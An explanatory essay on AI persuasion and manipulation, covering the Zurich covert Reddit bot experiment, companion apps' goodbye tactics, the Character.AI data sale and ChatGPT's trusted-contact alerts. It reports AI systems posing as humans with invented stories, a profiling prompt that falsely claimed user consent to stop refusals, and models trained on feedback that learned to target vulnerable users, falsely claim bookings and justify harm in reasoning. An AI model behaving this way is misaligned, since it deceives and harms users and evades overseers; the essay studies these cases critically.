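The models seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and champion debaters in experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive. After coaching, the experts matched an AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* supports this explanation, since the changes that most increased persuasion also tended to put more factual claims into the conversation.

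None of this settles how persuasive AI could be with a richer profile. An assistant that someone has confided in for a year has far more information about them than the five labels used in the Reddit experiment. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies test generic messages, often a single one that people read and rate.

In the Reddit experiment, models without user profiles persuaded almost as many people on r/ChangeMyView as models with them. If the covert profiling wronged those people, the reason can't be that it gave the models a measurable advantage in persuading them. Nor is this a clear case of harm through accuracy, in which a correct inference makes the harm possible. The objection has to rest on the profiling itself or on what all three conditions shared: nobody consented, nobody knew that the replies came from AI, and some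 of the replies were lies.

### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that secrecy was essential because people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, and because someone trying to manipulate a forum would be unlikely to announce it. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) also reports their claim that 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible on a forum that receives about 7,000. They also said that people go to r/ChangeMyView to hear arguments against their own views, and that a team member had read every comment before it was posted.

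The point about realism is serious, because paid volunteers who have agreed to a debate may give ground more easily than people defending an opinion they care about. The moderators replied in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method deceives nobody, but it can't show how a real poster would have answered.

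A later experiment suggests a better compromise. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. People can agree to join a study like this without knowing what it tests and learn its purpose afterwards, so researchers can test hidden persuasion on people who know they are in a study, at least when the researchers supply the chatbot.

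Kalla's result also makes the danger the Zurich team wanted to expose seem smaller, although a chatbot that waits for economic policy to come up may have few chances to persuade anyone. People on r/ChangeMyView had asked for an argument, so they were more like Kalla's second group.

Posing as humans may not have helped the bots. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. The finding may not carry over to Reddit, because the topics were mild, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people on Reddit might ignore an account labelled as AI. If it does carry over, a label would protect readers'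 right to know who is speaking but wouldn't make them harder to persuade.

### What the moderators and Reddit objected to

The forum bans undisclosed AI content. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over, and the moderators said they would have refused if asked. They also objected that the researchers had targeted posters "in personal ways that they did not sign up for".

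This second complaint holds up even though the posts were public. A man who asks strangers to challenge his view on teachers' pay has agreed to hear their arguments, but not to have someone go through his last 100 comments, perhaps including some from a forum about divorce, and work out his ethnicity. In terms of contextual integrity, the information has moved from people who were sharing experiences to someone trying to win an argument with him. Any member could have read the same comments, but hardly anyone would take the trouble, whereas software makes it easy to do this to everybody.

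Researchers have got used to treating public posts as free to study. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or something similar. The Zurich team also intervened in the discussions, which a rule about reading posts would not cover. A moderator quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* made the same distinction, saying that the forum is happy to help researchers who ask first, but that this team was manipulating members and not just observing data.

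Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment wrong "on both a moral and legal level", said it broke the site's user agreement, and announced formal legal demands. Ho reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts and that Reddit hid the posts of 21 within two weeks. The abstract's observation that no member ever suspected AI is therefore true only of the accounts whose posts Reddit did not hide.

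The prompt for the profiling model included the statement that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. No user had done either. The statement was most likely meant to keep the model from refusing, though the prompt doesn't give a reason. Whoever wrote it evidently knew that consent would have made the profiling acceptable. A safeguard that can be bypassed with an unverified claim of consent also offers little protection to the people whose posts go into the model, since they aren't there to contradict the claim.

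### The university's response

The university's ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024 as one of four related studies. It called the Reddit study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the committee had considered arguments based on values, but the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

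After the moderators complained, the committee formally warned the lead researcher but defended publication because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. The researchers also defended the study at first, but Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they then apologised, gave up publication and stopped using the data. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

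The university also told reporters that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, so responsibility lay with the researchers. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reported that Zurich's data protection commissioner was worried about the profiling but unsure whether to investigate the university or the individuals. The abstract, however, cites the university's approval. When an institution approves a project but nobody there is in charge of it, it can easily end up giving advice that no one has to follow.

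### When researchers may go without consent

Research ethics allows exceptions to consent. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), gives four conditions. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify the exception. Fourth, the researchers must tell participants what happened as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst adds that research inside a community needs permission from whoever looks after it, much as a researcher asks a school before studying its pupils.

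The strongest argument for the Zurich study is the value of the knowledge. Its case on risk is weak, because one bot posed as a trauma counsellor. Hurst thinks this alone probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but admits that a committee might not have foreseen it. Kalla's experiment seems to weaken the claim that no other method would have worked. The researchers asked the moderators for permission to explain themselves to the forum, but they had not asked for permission to start the study.

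The University of Zurich's current rules are stricter than Hurst's on one point. Its *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), dated after the experiment, requires researchers who collect data covertly to get each participant's explicit written consent before using the data. With 478 posts to analyse, the team could have contacted everyone who wrote one. Some would have refused, and their refusals would have skewed the results, perhaps badly if the people who felt most deceived were those whose minds had changed. That would have been a real loss to the science, but it follows from letting people decide whether to take part.

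### The precedent at Facebook

Researchers who study people online had already been through a similar dispute over a Facebook experiment. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer positive posts from friends and others fewer negative ones. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote.

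The three researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they signed up. This doesn't meet the standard of valid consent, because accepting a general policy doesn't help anyone understand a specific experiment. The journal later published a note of concern that the study may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. The Zurich team couldn't argue that users had consented by accepting Reddit's terms, because those terms prohibited what the team was doing.

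Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities, told The Atlantic in *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) that the Reddit study "felt a lot more personal" than Facebook's experiment. Facebook built no profile of anyone in order to argue with them, and every post it showed came from a real friend. But Facebook's experiment was worse in one respect. It tried to change people's moods by filtering what they saw, whereas the people on Reddit got arguments they could read, check and answer. Which of the two was more manipulative depends on what counts as manipulation.

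### Hidden influence or careless influence

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction is enough for most cases, but when a secret profile helped to choose a true argument, people can inspect the argument without knowing how it was chosen.

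In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. The manipulator finds and exploits weak points in how that person decides. They worry about profiling because it can find weak points particular to one individual. On their view, manipulation takes away people's authorship of their choices, because people can't take account of an influence they don't know about.

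Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), denies that manipulation has to be hidden. A man who sulks openly until his friend cancels her plans is manipulating her, even if she knows it. For Klenk, influence is manipulative when it is careless about reasons, meaning that the manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether the method shows the other person any good reason for it.

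To compare the two accounts, suppose the man who wants higher pay for physics teachers has written comments suggesting he is a conservative from a small town.

**Disclosed profiling, true arguments.** An account labelled as AI tells him that it has read his public comments, guesses that he leans conservative, and will therefore concentrate on what the plan would do to the school's budget. Its figures are correct. For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum this isn't manipulation, since the influence is disclosed and he can reply that the guess is wrong. For Klenk, it depends on how the software chose the argument. If it wrote 16 drafts and kept the one most likely to win a delta, its designers were careless about reasons in Klenk's sense, even if that draft happens to contain good ones. This criticism wouldn't apply if the software picked the draft most likely to help him understand the question.

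One difficulty for Klenk is that members of r/ChangeMyView also pick the arguments they expect to win deltas, as barristers and politicians pick the ones they expect to win cases and votes. If all of them are manipulators, calling someone a manipulator is a much weaker criticism. Klenk could reply that most of them also care whether their arguments are good. Many do, but then whether someone counts as a manipulator depends on motives that the person reading the argument can't see.

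**Covert profiling with true arguments.** The man gets the same reply without the label or the explanation. He can check the figures, but he doesn't know why the argument was about budgets rather than pupils. Part of the influence is therefore hidden, and the next question under the first account is whether it exploits a weakness. If he cares about public spending, an argument about budgets addresses a reason he already has, much as a good teacher would. If the profile suggests that he resents cities, and the reply dwells on city schools taking all the physics teachers, it exploits a weakness even if every sentence is true. Separating these two replies seems right, but it would be hard in practice, because the researchers gave the models five labels and had no easy way to tell how the models used them.

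On Klenk's account, the secrecy makes no difference to whether the reply is manipulative. Whether the reply was generic or personalised makes no difference either, since the same kind of tournament chose both. This fits the results rather well, but it doesn't explain why the moderators were angry about the profiles. Their complaint makes more sense as one about privacy and consent, and it would stand even if every profiled reply had been an honest argument. *LLM-Generated Ads* cites a study that suggests users see it this way too. People often failed to notice personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers, but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them.

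**Invented personal stories.** In this case, the account replies as an invented English teacher of twenty years who saw a physics colleague's pay rise split the staff room. This is manipulation on both accounts of the term, because the story works only while he doesn't know it is false, and nobody who cared about giving him good reasons would make up the evidence. Novels also make true points through invented people, but their readers know this, whereas he takes the story as testimony that something happened.

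The bots' actual stories were much worse than this one. According to the moderators, one bot claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another posed as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers checked replies for harmful content but let these through, apparently because they didn't count the falsehood itself as a harm. The abstract doesn't separate replies containing invented stories from the rest, so readers can't tell from it how many deltas those stories earned.

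The bots' lies about personal experience are the hardest part of the experiment to defend. They didn't depend on profiling users, so a ban on profiling would not have stopped them. A rule against false claims of experience would have, while still letting the researchers test arguments. The lies also harmed people who never argued with a bot. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) includes the groups the bots impersonated among those the researchers wronged. A real survivor who tells his story on r/ChangeMyView now faces readers who wonder whether a language model wrote it.

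## Companion chatbots and users who become attached

Users of a companion chatbot know they are talking to software, unlike the people in the Reddit experiment, who unknowingly met a bot in a single argument. Many return every day for friendship, romance or comfort. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports from a court filing that Character.AI has 12 million monthly users, who typically spend two hours a day on it. In that time, a system gathers plenty of evidence about who is lonely and what keeps them talking. A company that earns more the longer people stay can end up exploiting this evidence even if nobody there intends to.

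### How training can single out vulnerable users

A company can train a chatbot on its users' reactions by recording which replies get a thumbs-up or lead to a longer conversation, then training the chatbot to make such replies more likely. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, described a simple version in 2023. The company trained a second model to predict which replies would keep people talking, and used it to reject the chatbot's low-scoring drafts. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

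A companion chatbot can learn to be clingy with lonely users without anyone writing a rule for it. If clingy replies keep lonely users coming back but irritate everyone else, training that rewards retention will favour clinginess towards users whose conversations show they are lonely.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that training a model on user ratings can teach it to encourage harmful behavior. The researchers took a small Meta model that already behaved safely and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. They trained it on the users' ratings of its replies, then repeated the process. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. When every user rewarded encouragement to act on these temptations, the model was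 giving it within a few rounds.

Real users would not all reward encouragement, so the researchers also tried a version in which only 2% did. These users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and kept giving everyone else proper advice. The result held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, because the model could use any cue that separated the two groups.

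Suppose that 20 vulnerable users in a thousand approve only of encouragement and the other 980 only of honest advice. A model that is honest with everyone gets 980 approvals, one that encourages everyone gets 20, and one that can tell the groups apart gets all 1,000. Training therefore rewards the model for identifying even a small group of vulnerable users, and the better it gets at this, the fewer other people see anything wrong. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language could not distinguish the model that targeted 2% of users from the original.

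The safeguards the researchers tried were disappointing. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful advice, though it improved the model's test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a setting where the booking tool kept failing, this filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that it had made the booking, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. A company that relied on reading this reasoning might see only mild paternalism and miss the harm.

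The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. It shows how training on such users' ratings affects a model, but not how common such users are. At about the same time, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a related effect with real people. Ordinary training on human ratings made a model better at convincing them that its wrong answers were right.

A much larger case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad plans, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed the combined effect of several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for weakening its protection against flattery. Tests before release had looked good, and trial users had liked the new version. The public noticed the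 problem quickly because the update flattered users in general, whereas flattery aimed at one user in fifty would be much harder to spot.

### What companion apps reply when users say goodbye

A user who says goodbye tells a companion app that they are about to leave, so the app can easily try to stop them without any subtle inference. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond to goodbyes. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving.

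PolyBuzz's companions did so 59% of the time, Talkie's 57%, Replika's 31%, Character.AI's 26.5% and Chai's 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish; with it, the average would be 31%.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Participants talked for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4, then had to send a goodbye. The companion answered with one of the tactics or with a polite farewell. Participants could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. Some replies in the first part of the study used more than one tactic, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

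| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | From the reply in the experiment | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
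| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 13% | "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | | |
| Polite farewell, for comparison | | "Goodbye and take care" | 16 seconds | 0.2 |

Hinting at something more worked best at keeping people in the conversation. They stayed about six times as long as after a polite farewell and sent about 16 times as many messages, slightly above the paper's headline figure of 14 times. The increase was small in absolute terms, at 82 extra seconds and three or four extra messages. The multiples are large because hardly anyone writes anything after a polite farewell.

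All five tactics made people write more partly by annoying them, and the questionnaires suggested that the hint also made them curious. Enjoyment wasn't why they stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had written more. These people all knew they were talking to AI. Three-quarters of them repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, including one who kept reassuring the companion while trying to leave.

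In another experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye and the chatbot's reply. The pleading and restraining replies made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A company that cared only about keeping its customers would therefore drop the pleading and keep the hint, which works best.

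The experiments did not test attachment, since participants had known the companion for at most 15 minutes. The hint worked just as well after five minutes. The effect could be much stronger on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, or weaker if they have stopped noticing the hints.

It is also unclear why the apps reply like this. Training on engagement would explain it, but so would a developer's instructions or the romantic fiction that language models learn from. Chai had published its method for making conversations longer, yet it had the lowest rate of these replies among the five apps that sold extras. Whatever the cause, no companion needs its user to stay, so the plea in the table is manipulative under both accounts of manipulation applied to the Reddit bots.

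### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Julian De Freitas and other colleagues also published some of the best evidence in companions' favour in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). In one experiment, a session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week, and it consistently reduced their loneliness. Much of the benefit seemed to come from feeling heard. But a week is too short to show whether people start to see less of their friends.

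A longer trial had less encouraging results. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, reports on 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier by the end than those who chose their own, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. In every group, the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. Heavy use may isolate people, or isolated people may use chatbots more. The trial can't settle which, because nobody was assigned to heavy use. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT helped people overall.

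Companion chatbots may greatly benefit some users. In a survey that Bethanie Maples and colleagues published in 2024, thirty of 1,006 students who used Replika said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. But a survey of current users misses anyone who had left. Smalley notes that at least seven families have sued Character.AI over suicides or other mental-health harm.

These findings are compatible, because a companion could comfort most of its users and seriously harm a few. Williams and colleagues deliberately produced this pattern. If 2% of users were harmed, a study of 314 people would include about six of them, and a good average result would hide the harm to them.

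### Consent to a relationship that changes what people want

Suppose a recently widowed man subscribes to a companion chatbot to talk to over dinner. A year later he prefers it to his old friends, who are slow to reply and sometimes cross with him. He now wants this, although he didn't when he signed up.

One view is that this is the widower's own business. People often agree to things that will change them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people deciding whether to have a child can't know what it will be like or what they will care about afterwards. Hardly anyone concludes that they can't consent to becoming parents. The widower could at least understand what kind of change was likely, and without the companion he might be eating alone. If he knows what he is doing, stopping him would be hard paternalism.

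On the opposing view, dependence undermines his later consent. Valid consent has to be open to withdrawal, and the companion has changed the man who would have to withdraw it. The company can't treat his contentment after a year as independent evidence that the arrangement suits him, because the product helped to create that contentment. Even Mill, who firmly defended adults' choices, thought that nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, since he would be giving up the freedom that made his choices worth respecting.

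The widower's case is far milder because he can cancel whenever he likes, but cancelling may hurt. De Freitas and colleagues mention that Replika users reported something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play from the app.

How a user became attached to a chatbot seems to matter more than whether he depends on it. A man who would be heartbroken to leave his wife can still consent to his marriage, so dependence alone can't be the objection. On the philosopher John Christman's account of autonomy, a desire is, roughly, a person's own if he would not reject it on learning how he came to have it. Suppose a widower learned that the company behind his companion chatbot had tried hundreds of replies on people like him and kept the ones that led them to cancel plans with friends. He would probably feel used. If he learned only that the chatbot had been patient and had remembered his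 wife's name, he would have little to complain about.

Christman's test is hard for the widower to apply because he doesn't know how the company trained the companion. So his consent should count only if the company has told him what it trains its companions to achieve. A sentence such as "We train our companions to make conversations longer" would be more useful to him than most privacy policies. But disclosure would not be enough on its own, because someone already dependent might read the sentence and carry on, as many smokers do after reading the warning on the packet.

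In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues propose judging a relationship with an AI as it develops. His consent is only part of what matters under this approach. They call it "social reward hacking" when a system uses social cues to win good ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. The pleading goodbyes fit this description well.

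Kirk and colleagues also want researchers to examine conflicts within the user. For example, the widower's comfort tonight may conflict with his recovery over the next year, and his evenings with the companion may crowd out time with his friends. Satisfaction ratings would not reveal either conflict, because he would rate the companion highly every night.

Somebody has to find out whether his friendships are suffering. The company is the obvious candidate, but it would then have to infer even more about his life, which raises problems of accuracy and privacy. It might be better to study volunteers over a long period and use the results to change the product for everyone. That would fit Kirk and colleagues' call for a science of AI safety based on real conversations, and it would not require surveillance of every lonely customer.

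### What a duty of loyalty would forbid

Doctors and lawyers gain power over people by winning their trust, so the law treats them as fiduciaries, who must act in the interests of their patients or clients. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that many online companies should have similar but narrower duties, because they invite people's trust and know far more about their users than their users know about them. This reasoning fits companion apps better than search engines or shops, because a companion app's main product is a relationship that the user trusts.

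Balkin's duties are confidentiality, care and loyalty. Suppose a companion's maker infers that the widower is at his lowest on Sunday evenings. The duty of loyalty would forbid the maker to time a subscription offer for then, to have the companion plead with him when he says goodnight, or to train the companion on whatever keeps men in his state talking. The maker could still charge him a fair price, and could use the same inference to help him, for example by having the companion ask on Sunday afternoon whether he would like to ring his brother.

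A duty of loyalty has an advantage over consent because it doesn't depend on the widower continuing to judge his situation well. A lawyer can't escape this duty by adding a permission to the small print, and neither could the company.

Lina Khan and David Pozen made the main objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors already owe duties to their company's shareholders. If a company makes its money by holding people's attention, its users' interests will often conflict with its shareholders' interests, and its directors can't be loyal to both. Doctors also have financial interests, but a decent medical practice doesn't need to keep its patients ill to make money.

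Balkin replies that directors have to obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. A statute that created duties to users would limit what directors may do for shareholders, much as pollution laws do. This is a good answer to the legal point, but Khan and Pozen also worried that a duty strict enough to protect users might forbid the whole business model, and that a duty that left that model intact might do little except make the company look trustworthy.

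Whether a companion app can stop using manipulative replies to users who say goodbye probably depends on how its company earns money. A company that charges a flat monthly fee could survive without them, but one whose advertising revenue grows with each minute of use would have more to lose. Flourish, the app that never used them, is run as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. It also sold no extras and focused on wellness, so we can't tell which of these features explains the difference.

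### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell all or nearly all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A bankrupt company has to raise what it can for its creditors, which makes its promises to users harder to keep. The conflict that Khan and Pozen described between the interests of users and shareholders becomes one between users and creditors.

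The assets in Character.AI's sale included the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The sale also covered risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026). If those scores reflect signs of distress, the buyer would get the company's conclusions about users' minds as well as their chats.

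Character.AI had given users contradictory assurances about their data. Its privacy policy included the statement "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). But Smalley found that the policy also let the company transfer personal data if the business was sold, and that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while looking for a buyer.

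The chatbots promised more privacy than the policy did. When users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbots replied that nothing would be shared without their "explicit permission". Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test by consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised that everything "stays just between you and me".

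This is far from valid consent. Users who confide in a companion are more likely to believe it than to look up the policy, and the company is responsible for both. Even users who read the policy would have agreed only to a possible transfer to an unknown company for unknown uses.

Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale, arguing that state law bars it, especially for sensitive chats and chats that users wrote as minors. Constantin reports that they also complained that nothing would require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete users' data on request. Smalley quotes an analyst who thought the buyer would still have to follow the old policy, but could change it if users agreed.

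In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Rijo (2026) reports that the sale contract required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's assurances to the buyer about users' consent would lapse once the sale closed. The court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

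Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's auction with a bid of over $32 million, after first offering $10 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer is to receive the brand, the website and apps, the AI models, and adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories. In an important concession, the sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. The court still has to approve the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete it around 31 December.

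Character.AI makes a serious argument that this is not a sale to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs will keep the service running and users will keep their companions. The widower might especially want his chats preserved, since deleting them would erase his companion's record of everything he had told it. But he could also keep them if the transfer required fresh consent. The new owner could get access to an account only when its user logs in and agrees, and the old company could delete the rest after a few months. The creditors would probably get less money, because many people would never log in again.

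Fresh consent would still be imperfect for the most attached users. Someone told to accept the new owner or lose a companion of three years is not choosing very freely. They would need a third option, such as keeping the companion while the new owner agrees not to use the old chats for anything else. Balkin's approach would provide much the same protection without asking them, because he holds that a company's duties should follow the data to whoever receives it.

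Excluding minors' accounts also leaves gaps. A user who confided in a chatbot at 15 and is now 19 has an adult's account, and the announcement doesn't mention chats from before a user turned 18. The buyer will also get the models. Jones wants the court to find out how Character.AI built them before the sale, because the company may have used data it had no right to use. If it trained them on children's chats, excluding the children's accounts won't undo that training.

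### What California's law requires

The attorneys general also argued that nobody can transfer the platform without the safeguards that state companion-chatbot laws require. California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, but not customer-service bots or simple voice assistants.

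The law requires operators to tell users that a companion is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a published procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including referring users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they made such referrals. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

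Users the operator knows are minors get more protection. The operator must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging them to engage in sexual conduct. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* notes that Character.AI had already gone further by ending open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025.

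Most of these requirements have little effect on attachment. Telling adults that a companion is AI doesn't help much when they already know, as the people who politely said goodbye to a chatbot did. Someone who spends two hours a day on an app would never see a three-hour reminder. An earlier draft of the bill addressed attachment more closely by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that part before passing the law, so the law doesn't address chatbots that manipulate users who try to say goodbye. China's rules on companions address dependence directly.

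## ChatGPT's warnings to relatives and police

California requires companion chatbots to refer users at risk to a crisis service, which leaves the user to decide whether to call. OpenAI goes further with ChatGPT and, in some circumstances, tells a friend, a parent or the police that a user may be in danger or may endanger others. A timely warning could save a life, but it also discloses a conclusion about the user's state of mind to someone the user wasn't talking to, and nobody can take it back if it is wrong.

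### How an alert reaches a friend or a parent

OpenAI previewed the idea of trusted contacts in September 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), and began releasing the feature in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works.

Suppose a 22-year-old student uses ChatGPT's settings to nominate his sister as the person to notify if he may be at risk of self-harm. He can name only one person, who must be an adult. She has a week to accept an invitation that explains the role, and the feature stays off until she does. Eight months later, he writes to ChatGPT about wanting to die, and an automated system flags the conversation. ChatGPT tells him that his sister may be notified, encourages him to contact her himself and suggests ways to begin. A small team of specially trained people then reviews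 the case, within an hour if possible. If they think the concern may be serious, his sister gets a short email, text or app notification. She learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way. The message asks her to check on him and links to advice on how to talk about it.

The message leaves out everything he wrote. That protects his privacy, since he may have told ChatGPT things he would never tell her, but it also means she can't tell whether he wrote a farewell or a song lyric. OpenAI concedes that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". Telling him first is probably the best part of the design, because he knows about the message and can ring her before it arrives.

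Alerts to parents came earlier. A parent or guardian whose account is linked to a teenager's can receive one when OpenAI finds signs that the teenager is in acute distress. The teenager has much less say than the student, who could have picked anyone he knew. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025, a teenager had to accept the link, but OpenAI told the parent if the teenager later broke it.

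Parents are responsible for their children, and a fourteen-year-old in distress may not be able to judge who should know, so a weaker form of consent is defensible here. But the parent may be the cause of the distress. If a boy is in distress because he is gay and afraid of his father, an alert with no chat details will still lead his father to question him. An adult in that position would nominate somebody else. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt, to be alerted instead when the conversation suggests that home isn't safe.

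### An opt-in that users have trouble finding

In September 2026, an NPR reporter looked for Trusted Contact as an ordinary user would (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). ChatGPT had never mentioned it to her, her editor or several other users she asked. A colleague opened a new account and saw nothing about it during sign-up. When the colleague asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work with voice and that adoption had been "good", but gave no numbers. In typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who seems to be struggling.

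Users who sign up come about as close to giving valid consent as they do for anything ChatGPT does with an inference. The student knew who would get the message, roughly what it would contain and what would trigger it, and he could change his mind. The feature does nothing for users who haven't signed up. If one user in 50 had a contact, and people in danger were no more likely than others to have one, OpenAI could alert somebody for 30 of every 1,500 people in danger.

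People seriously considering suicide may well be less likely to name someone to be warned. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that they believe they are a burden on others, and doubted that a chatbot could help them overcome this belief. Another psychologist, Ursula Whiteside, had run focus groups with people who had lived with suicidal thoughts. They liked the idea of naming someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset.

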